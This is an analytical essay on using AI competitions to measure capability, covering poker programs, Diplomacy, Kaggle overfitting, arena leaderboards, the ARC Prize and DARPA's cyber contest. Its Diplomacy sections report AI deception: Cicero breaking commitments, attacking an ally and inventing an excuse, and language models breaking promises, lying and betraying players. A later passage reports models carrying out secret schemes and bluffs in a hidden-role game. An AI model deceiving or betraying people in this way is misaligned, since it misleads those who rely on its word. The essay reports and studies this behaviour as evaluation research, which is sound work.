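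Libratus had three parts. The first was a "blueprint", an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of the game. The program computed it in advance by playing against itself. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much more it would have won with the actions it had not chosen, and it then chose the better ones more often.

In the later rounds, the second part replaced the blueprint with a new strategy for the rest of the hand, computed during play from the exact cards and the opponent's exact bet. A player cannot solve part of a poker hand in isolation, because the right play depends on what the opponent could have done earlier. Libratus therefore looked for a strategy that left the opponent no better off than the blueprint did, whatever cards the opponent held. In a small version of poker, responding to unexpected bets this way reduced exploitability from 147 to 12 big blinds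 per 100 hands.

Overnight, the third part picked the opening-round bet sizes that the professionals used most and the blueprint handled least precisely. It then computed responses to them, so the professionals' search for weaknesses helped to fix the program.

Before the match, Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands, plus or minus 2.8. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the 2016 competition by 1.2 and 2.4. Libratus's blueprint alone did no better than Baby Tartanian8, so the improvement came mostly from computing during play. Provost and colleagues report that the competition ended in 2018, when its strict limits on computing no longer suited programs that computed during play.

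One well-equipped laboratory therefore went well beyond what entrants in the open competition had shown to be possible, but it drew on the competition to do so. Brown and Sandholm had won the competition twice, and they chose most of the blueprint's bet sizes by studying those used by earlier leading entrants.

Their next program, Pluribus, played the six-player game. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe its main advance as a search that looks only a limited distance ahead, because extra players make it impractical to solve to the end of a hand. With more than two players, collusion and kingmakers can affect the result, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma contests. Brown and Sandholm told the professionals not to collude and hid each one's identity from the others.

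Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 2.5) over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 1.5). Both results are statistically significant, but the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus.

Neither result would have been significant without a technique called AIVAT, which removes much of the luck from a score. If the next shared card is worth 5 big blinds more to a player than the average of all the cards that could have come, AIVAT subtracts 5 big blinds from that player's result. It makes a similar correction when a program with a known strategy chooses between actions at random. These corrections average out to zero even if the estimates behind them are poor, so they don't favour either side.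 In practice, AIVAT cuts the variance about ninefold, which reduces the standard error to about a third.

### Language models at the table

The programs described so far were built for poker, but PokerBattle.ai, a contest held in late 2025, had nine general-purpose language models play one another. According to Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, each model began with $100,000, and they played at four nine-player tables with a big blind of $20. Each model played 3,799 hands, according to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*. OpenAI's o3 won with a profit of $36,691, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641 and xAI's Grok with $28,796.

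The gap between first and second was $3,050, or about 152 big blinds. Over 3,799 hands, that is 4 big blinds per 100 hands, close to the win rate of a strong professional. The Pluribus results can be used to estimate how large a gap luck alone would produce, which helps in judging whether this one reflects a difference in skill.

1. Pluribus's standard error was 0.025 big blinds a hand over 10,000 hands. Multiplying by the square root of 10,000 gives a standard deviation of 2.5 big blinds for a single hand.
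2. AIVAT had already divided that figure by about three, so the unadjusted standard deviation was about 7.5.
3. Over 3,799 hands, the standard error of one player's average is 7.5/√3,799, or 0.12 big blinds a hand. That is 12 per 100 hands.
4. For the difference between two players, it is about √2 times as large, or 17 per 100 hands.

The gap of 4 is less than a quarter of one standard error. Two equally good players would finish at least that far apart about four times in five. Each model would have to play about 280,000 hands for a real difference of that size to equal two standard errors. The estimate is rough because Pluribus played at six-player tables against professionals. However, the language models often played too aggressively, which would tend to make their results more variable. Grok's result is also too close to o3's to show which is the better player.

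The contest does show that some models were better than others. By the same estimate, o3's winnings of 48 big blinds per 100 hands are about four standard errors above zero. But much of the money came from one very weak player, Meta's Llama 4, which played more than 60% of its hands and lost its entire $100,000. The top three models made $99,128 between them. According to van der Hoeven, the other models responded to Llama 4's weak play by trying to play more hands against it, so their profits partly reflect how well they exploited it.

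In February 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a company that runs data-science contests, added poker to Game Arena, their platform for games between AI models. The top eight models on its leaderboard played a knockout tournament of heads-up no-limit hold'em. Google DeepMind's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes the platform as the place "where we find out what these models can really do".

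TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* notes that every model in the host-run PokerBattle.ai tournament received the same initial prompt and had no tools. Both contests therefore show the models' default play, not the most they could do with help.

Different set-ups can also measure different skills. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker programs instead of playing directly, and Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first. *Poker Arena* scored seven models on nine aspects of play as well as on chips won. Claude Opus 4.6 finished first in 14 of 50 sessions and won $15,730 in chips, but ranked fifth on its average score for skill.

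### A fixed opponent instead of a field

A tester can avoid weak entrants by having every model play the same strong opponent. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, offer their own program as that opponent. It approximates an equilibrium and computes its strategy during play. It beat Slumbot, the last champion of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Every model plays 5,000 hands against the program, and AIVAT adjusts the scores for luck.

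The March 2026 results include some of the clearest examples of how misleading raw winnings can be. All figures are in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | Raw result | Adjusted for luck | Standard error of adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
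| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished well ahead in chips against a much better program. Even with the adjustment, 5,000 hands are too few to rank the best models. Testing GPT-5.4 cost $1,915, or 38 cents a hand. At that price, the 280,000 hands needed to separate the leaders of PokerBattle.ai would cost over $100,000 per model. (The folding program loses less than 75 because it sometimes wins when its opponent folds first.)

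The improvement since GPT-4 is far too large to be luck, but the newer models still made basic mistakes. GPT-5.3 misread the suits of its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

The benchmark does not measure exploitability, because GTO Wizard's program never adapts to its opponent. A model that always played rock in rock-paper-scissors would break even against an equilibrium player, and similar predictability can go undetected in the poker benchmark. Provost and colleagues suspect that the models are highly exploitable, since they seem to choose the best action for the hand they hold without disguising that hand. For instance, GPT-5.3 reraised before the first shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold whenever it did.

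Two months later, an outside team showed that the default results were well below what the same models could achieve. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) built a scaffold that reads the cards and the betting, labels the situation and retrieves the relevant advice from a library written by expert players. It usually narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions, and the model picks one. Against GTO Wizard's program, the scaffold reduced GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0. Claude Opus 4.7's losses fell from 17.0 to 8.7, but the standard error on the 8.7 is 6.4, so that improvement could be luck.

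The scaffold's library supplied a good deal of poker skill, so Li and colleagues are only partly right to describe the scaffold as bringing out skill that the models already had. When they removed the language model and always took the first action on the scaffold's list, the rules alone lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5 without the scaffold. The combination did better than either part, so the model contributed something the rules lacked. An evaluator who wants to know what a model has learned should not credit it with the experts' advice in the library, but one who wants to know what people could do with the model should count the whole system, since anyone who knows the game well could write such a library.

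## Diplomacy contests and the Cicero program

The programs in the prisoner's dilemma and poker contests communicated only through their moves. In the board game Diplomacy, players also talk, and they seldom do well without persuading others to help them. Evaluators worry about AI systems that can persuade and deceive, and Diplomacy could be used to test both abilities, though imperfectly, because a player can also win by moving armies well. Meta entered its program Cicero in a league of human players in 2022, and it did very well, but later research suggests that its negotiating contributed little to its success.

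### How the game works

Seven players each command a European power in 1901, on a map with 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins outright. Before each move, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit orders at the same time. A unit (an army or a fleet) can move, stay put or support another unit, including another player's. Equal forces block each other, so a player usually needs a neighbour's support to make progress.

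Agreements between players are not binding. France may promise to support a German attack and then invade Germany instead, and Germany finds out only when the orders take effect.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, who introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), explain why a program needs more than practice against copies of itself to play this game well. Such practice can eventually make a program unbeatable on average in two-player poker, but in Diplomacy it can produce habits that make no sense to human allies. An earlier program was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people, even when nobody was allowed to talk. Meta therefore needed human opponents to find out how good Cicero was.

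### Cicero's forty games

Cicero has a planner and a language model. The planner predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's moves. It then gives the language model an "intent", meaning the intended orders for Cicero and the recipient, and the language model writes a message to match. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score. Meta trained the language model on messages from about 40,000 games that people played on the website webDiplomacy.

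Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a "blitz" league on the same site, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Under the scoring rule given in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), if nobody had won by the end of the game year 1908, each player received a share of the points in proportion to the square of their number of supply centres. If the players finish with 12, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 centres, for example, the squares add up to 270, so the leader gets 144/270, or 53% of the points, for about a third of the centres.

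Cicero averaged 25.8%, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. This comparison makes Cicero's result look slightly better than it was, because the shares in each game add up to 100% and any share Cicero gains lowers the average of the other six players. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, and Cicero got 1.8 times that.

Cicero's rank depends on how many games a player must have played to be counted. It is tenth of 83 players in the supplement's table of scores, but six of the nine above it had played only one game, and one good game is enough for a high average. Cicero came fourth among the 46 who played more than once, and second among the 19 who played at least five games, behind a player who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament ranked players by their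 best three games out of a maximum of six, which favours people who play often, and only six of the 21 participants played five games or more.

Opponents did not know which games included Cicero. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research, but Meta did not announce Cicero's games, and players could not see one another's usernames. Brown and colleagues wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as a person. They also expected people who knew about it to treat it differently, because players in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the program to attack it. During the games, nobody mentioned playing against an AI, although one player voiced a suspicion in a chat afterwards. Meta told the players when the research was over.

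Meta controlled almost everything on Cicero's side. It ran each conversation on a separate machine to speed up replies, wrote sample opening messages for the program to imitate, and used a timing rule that made Cicero send about four times as many messages. The short turns probably helped too. Bakhtin and colleagues thought time pressure may have kept people from becoming suspicious of Cicero's mistakes, and they expected longer negotiations to be harder for Cicero.

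The outsiders in this test were Cicero's opponents, whom Meta had not chosen. They provided a human baseline, but only Meta tried to elicit better performance from Cicero.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they designed Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design partly supports this claim, since Cicero based its messages about the current turn on the moves it planned to make. But it revised those moves whenever it sent or received a message, and its earlier messages constrained the new plan only weakly. Its promises about later turns involved no planning. To save time in blitz games, Cicero based them on a model of what people would be likely to talk about.

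*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, disputes Meta's description with examples from the game records. According to the survey, Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep in a game where it played France. In another game, it attacked a player with whom it had a non-aggression agreement. When a player asked where it had been after its servers failed for ten minutes, it made up an excuse about a girlfriend.

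The two sides are partly talking about different things. "Largely honest" is a claim about frequency, and a few selected messages cannot refute it. Cicero's message about a girlfriend probably reflects its training data, since people write that sort of thing after being away from a game. However, the examples matter more than the rate to an evaluator looking for the upper limit of a system's capability. Meta had also designed Cicero to avoid deception, so the league results are weak evidence of how well a version built to lie would have done.

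### Separating strategy from negotiation

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured persuasion and promise-breaking directly. They ran 24 games in which people filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99, and told the players that a program was taking part. Before each round of negotiation, the players entered their planned moves. Persuasion succeeded if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. A player broke a promise if they agreed to a move and then did not order it.

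| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% | not applicable |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% | not applicable |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although it broke its commitments half as often as they did. The lower rate of broken commitments only weakly supports Meta's claim about frequency, because Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to find them, and only about half of the cases it flagged were real. The software also missed insincere offers of alliance.

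Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it filled 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Comparing results for the same power gives better evidence of its strength. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for human players.

Cicero was thus a much better player than these people but only about half as persuasive. However, players could usually tell by the end of a game which opponents were programs, and they lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of those to other people. Some may have rejected Cicero's suggestions because they came from a program, which could not have happened so easily in the anonymous league.

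Meta's own data from the league support the same conclusion, though. Brown and colleagues counted how often one player's unit supported another player's move and that move took place. Human players averaged 3.5 such moves per game and Cicero averaged 2.6. The orders Cicero had planned before any conversation would have produced 2.1, so talking helped it coordinate, but people coordinated better.

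Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, some of which could send messages. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The most useful kind of message added only 0.2 more than random messages copied from old games, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

The benefit of sending messages also depends on the opponents. In simulations by Brown and colleagues, a timing rule that made Cicero send more messages raised its score from 32.0% to 50.4% against six programs that imitated human play, but only from 14.3% to 15.7% against six copies of Cicero. The imitators had learned that friendly messages usually accompany friendly behaviour, so Cicero could exploit them just by sending more messages. Removing the intents that tied Cicero's messages to a plan did not lower its score against the imitators.

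A Diplomacy score therefore depends on tactics, negotiation, the country a player was assigned and the gullibility of the opponents. A win by a strong tactician is weak evidence of persuasive ability, and a loss is equally weak evidence of its absence, because a persuasive player may still move its armies badly.

### Language models in 2025

In 2025 the online publication Every released AI Diplomacy, open-source software that lets general-purpose language models play one another. On Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy* page, its makers wrote that OpenAI's o3 won by lying and betraying other players, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These are impressions from watching games, but they point to another problem with using wins to measure capability. If Claude lost because it was unwilling to deceive, its results do not show whether it is able to deceive.

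In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more systematic with an open research harness. They ran the matches themselves, and each model they tested played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. o3 came first with a score of 41.2, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second with 40.6.

When Duffy and colleagues repeated the test without negotiation, o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suggest that o3's good relations with other players had made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because, judging by the reported p-values (0.79 with negotiation and 0.021 without), the change in the lead is no larger than its standard error.

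Changing the prompt had a much clearer effect. With the original instructions, Mistral-Small ordered 58.9% of its units to stay where they were. Three rewrites, each urging more aggression, reduced this to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the final prompt, compared with three out of ten before. Luck alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in fifty.

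The quoted prompt changes are about moving units, not negotiating. An evaluator who used the win rate to measure persuasion would have seen it triple with no reason to think the model had become more persuasive. Duffy and colleagues deliberately used plain prompts for their main ranking, so it shows the models' default play.

Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether four models kept their promises in their next orders. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. They broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. The researchers infer that the models understood which promises would limit their freedom. Incompetence may explain part of the pattern, since the models often got support orders wrong, and an invalid order can break a promise without any deception.

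In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues came closer to isolating persuasion by replaying a single position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the other powers over. The board was the same each time, so tactical skill could not affect the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, and lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. But one small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other powers, so the experiment doesn't show what would persuade a person.

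### Open entry in 2026

Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a continuous online league, opened language-model Diplomacy to outside entrants. An entrant submits only a prompt, and Claude plays every seat. Since everyone uses the same model, differences in results come from the prompts and from luck, which makes this a more direct contest in elicitation than Cicero's league was. Players can attach formal pledges to their messages, such as a promise to stay out of a province, and the software records any they break. Except for outright winners, players are scored only on supply centres, so the record of broken pledges gives separate information about their behaviour.

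The league hides entrants' names during games to stop them from recognising their friends, a sensible precaution after the Southampton team's success in the prisoner's dilemma. But after 475 rounds its ladder listed only seven entries, and the top two belonged to the same person. Seven entries are unlikely to include the best prompt, and without human players the ratings can't be compared with an outside standard.

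Other designs are intended to measure social abilities more directly. *Welfare Diplomacy* changes the rules so that players must balance conquest against the welfare of their own population, which is meant to make cooperation easier to assess. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026), an open competition between negotiating programs, rewards entrants both for the deal they reach and for misleading their opponent. The GLEE Competition, held online in August 2026 with $6,000 in prizes, had separate types of game for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, and entrants' programs could face people as well as other programs.

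The most recent evidence on deception comes from a host-run contest described in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026). Current models played Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret "evil" team tries to avoid detection by the "good" players. Patel found that the models could carry out secret schemes together and improvise the necessary bluffs, though their long-term strategy was still limited. Recording results separately for each side helps distinguish skill at deceiving from skill at detecting deception, but an evil team's win may still reflect the good team's poor reasoning as well as its own bluffing.

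## Kaggle contests and overfitting to the test

Kaggle, which Google owns, is the most widely used platform for machine-learning contests. It also hosts Game Arena, where language models played poker. In most Kaggle contests, though, every team works on the same problem and a computer marks the answers. The teams don't play one another, so no kingmaker or gullible opponent can affect a score. The main threat is overfitting, because a team that sees its score after every attempt can adjust its entry to suit the test.

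### How a contest works

In the traditional format, each team receives training data with the answers and test data without them, and submits a prediction for every test item. Kaggle has secretly divided the test items into a public part and a private part. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows each team's best score on the public part. Kaggle reveals the private scores, which decide the winner, only after the deadline. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analysed a photo-quality contest with 1,830 submissions, in which 3,600 of the 12,000 test items were public and 8,400 were private.

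Kaggle also limits how many entries a team can submit each day, and each contest has rules on outside data. In a "code competition", teams never see the test items. They submit their programs, and Kaggle runs them on its own machines, without an internet connection and within a computing limit.

The private part matters because a team that submits many variants can get a high public score by luck. Suppose a program gets 80% of such items right in the long run. On 3,600 public items, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/3,600), or 0.67 percentage points. If a team submits 100 equally good variants that make independent mistakes, the luckiest should score about 2.5 standard errors, or 1.7 points, too high. With only 100 public items, it would score about 10 points too high. Real variants share many mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The private score doesn't have this upward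 bias, because nobody could use it to choose between variants.

A team that relies on the public score can drop in rank on the private test, as happened in a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It finished eighth on the private test.

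### How much overfitting there was

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, by comparing public scores with private ones. If teams were overfitting to the public test items, their public scores should have kept rising while their private scores stalled.

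Overfitting to the test was rare. In most of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two percentage points, and it was positive about as often as negative, as expected from chance. Five contests had larger gaps, and all five had unusual data. One had not split its test items at random, another had drawn all its data from seven people, and the other three had a public or private part of between 90 and 209 items. The most popular contest received more than 35,000 submissions and showed no large overfitting effect.

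Roelofs and colleagues found some overfitting among the best entries. In one contest, the public scores of the top tenth were about one point too high. Gaps between public and private scores that were larger than expected by chance were also more common among top entries than among teams' first attempts. But the effects were small, and they question whether limiting the reuse of a test makes results more reliable. They tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test items.

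Dangerous-capability tests are far smaller than that. Cybench has 40 tasks, and InterCode-CTF has 100. On 40 tasks, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the highest-scoring of 100 independent variants would score about 20 points too high. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes earlier studies of automated tuning that also found the problem was worst on small datasets, of around 1,000 items or fewer. Kaggle's entrants also knew that a hidden test would decide the prize, so they had a reason not to tune their entries to the public score. The 2019 result is therefore good evidence that Kaggle's design works, but it only weakly suggests that a contest without a hidden test would avoid overfitting.

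### The case for competitions as a gold standard

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, accept that overfitting was less of a problem than people had feared. They worry more about leaks, in which a system gets information that gives away the answers. A language model trained on much of the internet may have had the test in its training data. Every major model they tried could give detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network.

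Most of the paper's authors work at Kaggle, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument doesn't depend on their authority. If thousands of teams attempt a new task at the same time, it is new to all of them, and the organiser sees many independent approaches under the same conditions. A benchmark doesn't stay new for long, but a platform that keeps running contests can keep supplying new tasks.

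Some contests protect against both leaks and overfitting by using test answers that do not exist when entries close. In one, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers marked the predictions months later against newly published results. For the Konwinski Prize, the organisers froze the entries for three months and then tested them on software problems reported in the meantime.

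Ordinary contests are harder to protect from leaks. In a contest to find artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had generated the signals with less precise arithmetic than the background, and this tiny difference was enough to identify the signals. Sculley and colleagues point out that a large field of entrants quickly finds and reports such leaks, but they acknowledge that teams will exploit anything that improves their rank, so a leak may affect the results before the organiser hears of it.

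They report that combining the submissions to a contest gave a result little or no better than the top entry, and they conclude that Kaggle contests extract nearly all the signal in the data "within the competition's constraints". This claim bears directly on maximal capability, but they give no figures, and a combination of entries can't contain an idea that nobody had. In Axelrod's first tournament, for example, the sample program he had sent out would have won, but no combination of the entries would have revealed this. The qualification about constraints also matters a great deal, as the ARC Prize shows.

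### Private testing at a chat leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, had no hidden final test. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings by giving each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*, so that it beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). On the arena's scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the time.

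*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these match-ups, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the site and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

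To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap. They do, and a gap of 17 points is only about one standard error. But this supports the critics' argument, because a developer that enters many variants can pick the one with the luckiest score. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and noted that it disappears as new votes come in.

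LMArena's objection to the simulation was stronger, because the researchers chose arbitrarily how much the variants would differ. The paper also reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

LMArena added that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best one is good. This is correct for someone looking for maximal capability, because trying many variants is a form of elicitation, and the winner's score is trustworthy once fresh votes have confirmed it. Willison was disappointed that the company's first response did not address selective reporting, which hides how a developer's other variants performed. LMArena has since promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel.

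Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on arena questions helps, using three versions of one model with 0%, 30% or 70% arena data in the final training mix. On 500 arena-style questions, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a fixed rival. On a general-knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The improvement did not carry over to the second test, which suggests overfitting. LMArena objected that an AI judged the comparisons, so the experiment does not show how much human voters' ratings would change.

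### The ARC Prize and the cost of computing limits

The ARC Prize, a Kaggle contest run by a foundation of the same name, lets researchers compare entrants working under strict limits with commercial models that have no such limits. In its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People can solve these puzzles without training. The entrants' programs run offline on Kaggle's machines, so they can't call a commercial model, which runs on its developer's servers.

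According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, and the best solved 24% of the hidden puzzles at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The winners, two NVIDIA researchers, had fine-tuned a small model with 4 billion parameters. The contest closed on 3 November. Scores collected by the consultancy IntuitionLabs show that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% in December, and that the start-up Poetiq reached 54.0% with a scaffold around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.1, had scored 17.6%, less than the contest winner. Much of the gap therefore reflects rapid improvement in commercial models, as well as the contest's limits.

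The 2026 results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% target. A second contest used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no stated rules or goals. Its score compares the number of moves a system needs with the number people need on their first try. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The scores of the commercial models come from ARC Prize's results page and Faisal.

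| Test and year | Best under contest rules | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | 24.0% | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | 91.25% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026, standard set-up | 72.56% | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026, developer's preferred set-up | 72.56% | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

On ARC-AGI-2, the gap shrank from 30 points to less than 5, partly because scores were nearing the maximum. Chen's program still failed 8.75% of the puzzles, about twice GPT-6.2's 4.2%. On the newer test, the best entrant scored 27 points below the best commercial result.

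Within weeks, the 2025 contest was a badly misleading guide to what AI could do with these puzzles. It measured what people could achieve with a small budget and models they could download. Commercial results can cost far more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on that benchmark, at a cost of $26,000. A well-funded attacker would not have to respect a contest's limits, so a low score under them is poor evidence of safety. A high score is more informative because it shows what someone could do cheaply on their own machines, where no AI company can monitor or block them.

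More entrants do not necessarily make up for tight limits on computation. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to build programs that complete tasks in Minecraft. The organisers retrained each finalist's program for at most four days on a single graphics card. The number of teams rose from 37 in 2021 to 63 in 2022, but the number that beat the organisers' own program rose only from 10 to 11. Milani and colleagues infer that most of the additional teams were inexperienced. The ARC Prize also grew, to 8,466 teams across its two 2026 contests, but the models available to entrants improved as well, so nobody can tell how much the larger field contributed to the results.

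The contest bans commercial models because testing one requires sending the puzzles to the developer's servers, which counts as a leak under Sculley and colleagues' rule. ARC Prize instead tests commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set. The two columns of the table therefore come from different puzzles, and the commercial scores are less protected against leaks. Some models have also used the puzzles' standard colour codes without being told them, which suggests that they were trained on ARC data. The contest result is more trustworthy, but it comes from weaker systems.

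### Errors in both directions

Results on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the scaffold. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls a "provider adapter", also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with the provider adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

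OpenAI complained about the official ARC-AGI-3 test in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to a set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after each move. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without special settings keeps the comparison fair. However, that set-up understated what this model could do by a factor of about three.

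An outside team went further the same month. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without the scaffold and 95.35% with it. Much of this gain is probably real, but the team could study the public games while building the scaffold. It also reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger setting and kept the better result. Only a test on hidden games could show how much of the gain carries over.

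Under-elicitation lowers a contest score and overfitting raises it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a type of task with the best possible set-up, the winning entry would solve 45%, and overfitting adds 10 points on the contest's own tasks. The winner scores 55%, only 5 points below the true maximum. If the organiser retests the winner on fresh tasks, the score drops to 45%, which measures the winning entry more accurately but is 15 points below what the model can do. Fresh tasks correct for overfitting but not for under-elicitation, which shrinks only if someone finds a better set-up.

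## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Unlike entrants to the ARC Prize, they could use commercial models. They also had large budgets and up to two years to prepare, and they competed for millions of dollars in prizes. The contest drew more serious effort from outsiders than any other described so far, but DARPA's aim was to improve defence rather than to measure dangerous capabilities.

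### The forerunner, the stages and the money

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. In the final, seven machines spent eleven hours attacking one another's programs and defending their own. The organisers had written the programs for the contest, to run on a simplified operating system. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million and then played in a hacking contest against people.

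The new contest used real software. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report, that each system worked separately on the organisers' projects instead of attacking its rivals, so a team that could not win had little influence over which rival did.

Forty-two teams entered. DARPA's *AIxCC* programme page puts the total prize money at $29.5 million. Seven small businesses received $1 million each to develop their entries, and the top seven teams in the semi-final of August 2024 received $2 million each. The top three in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

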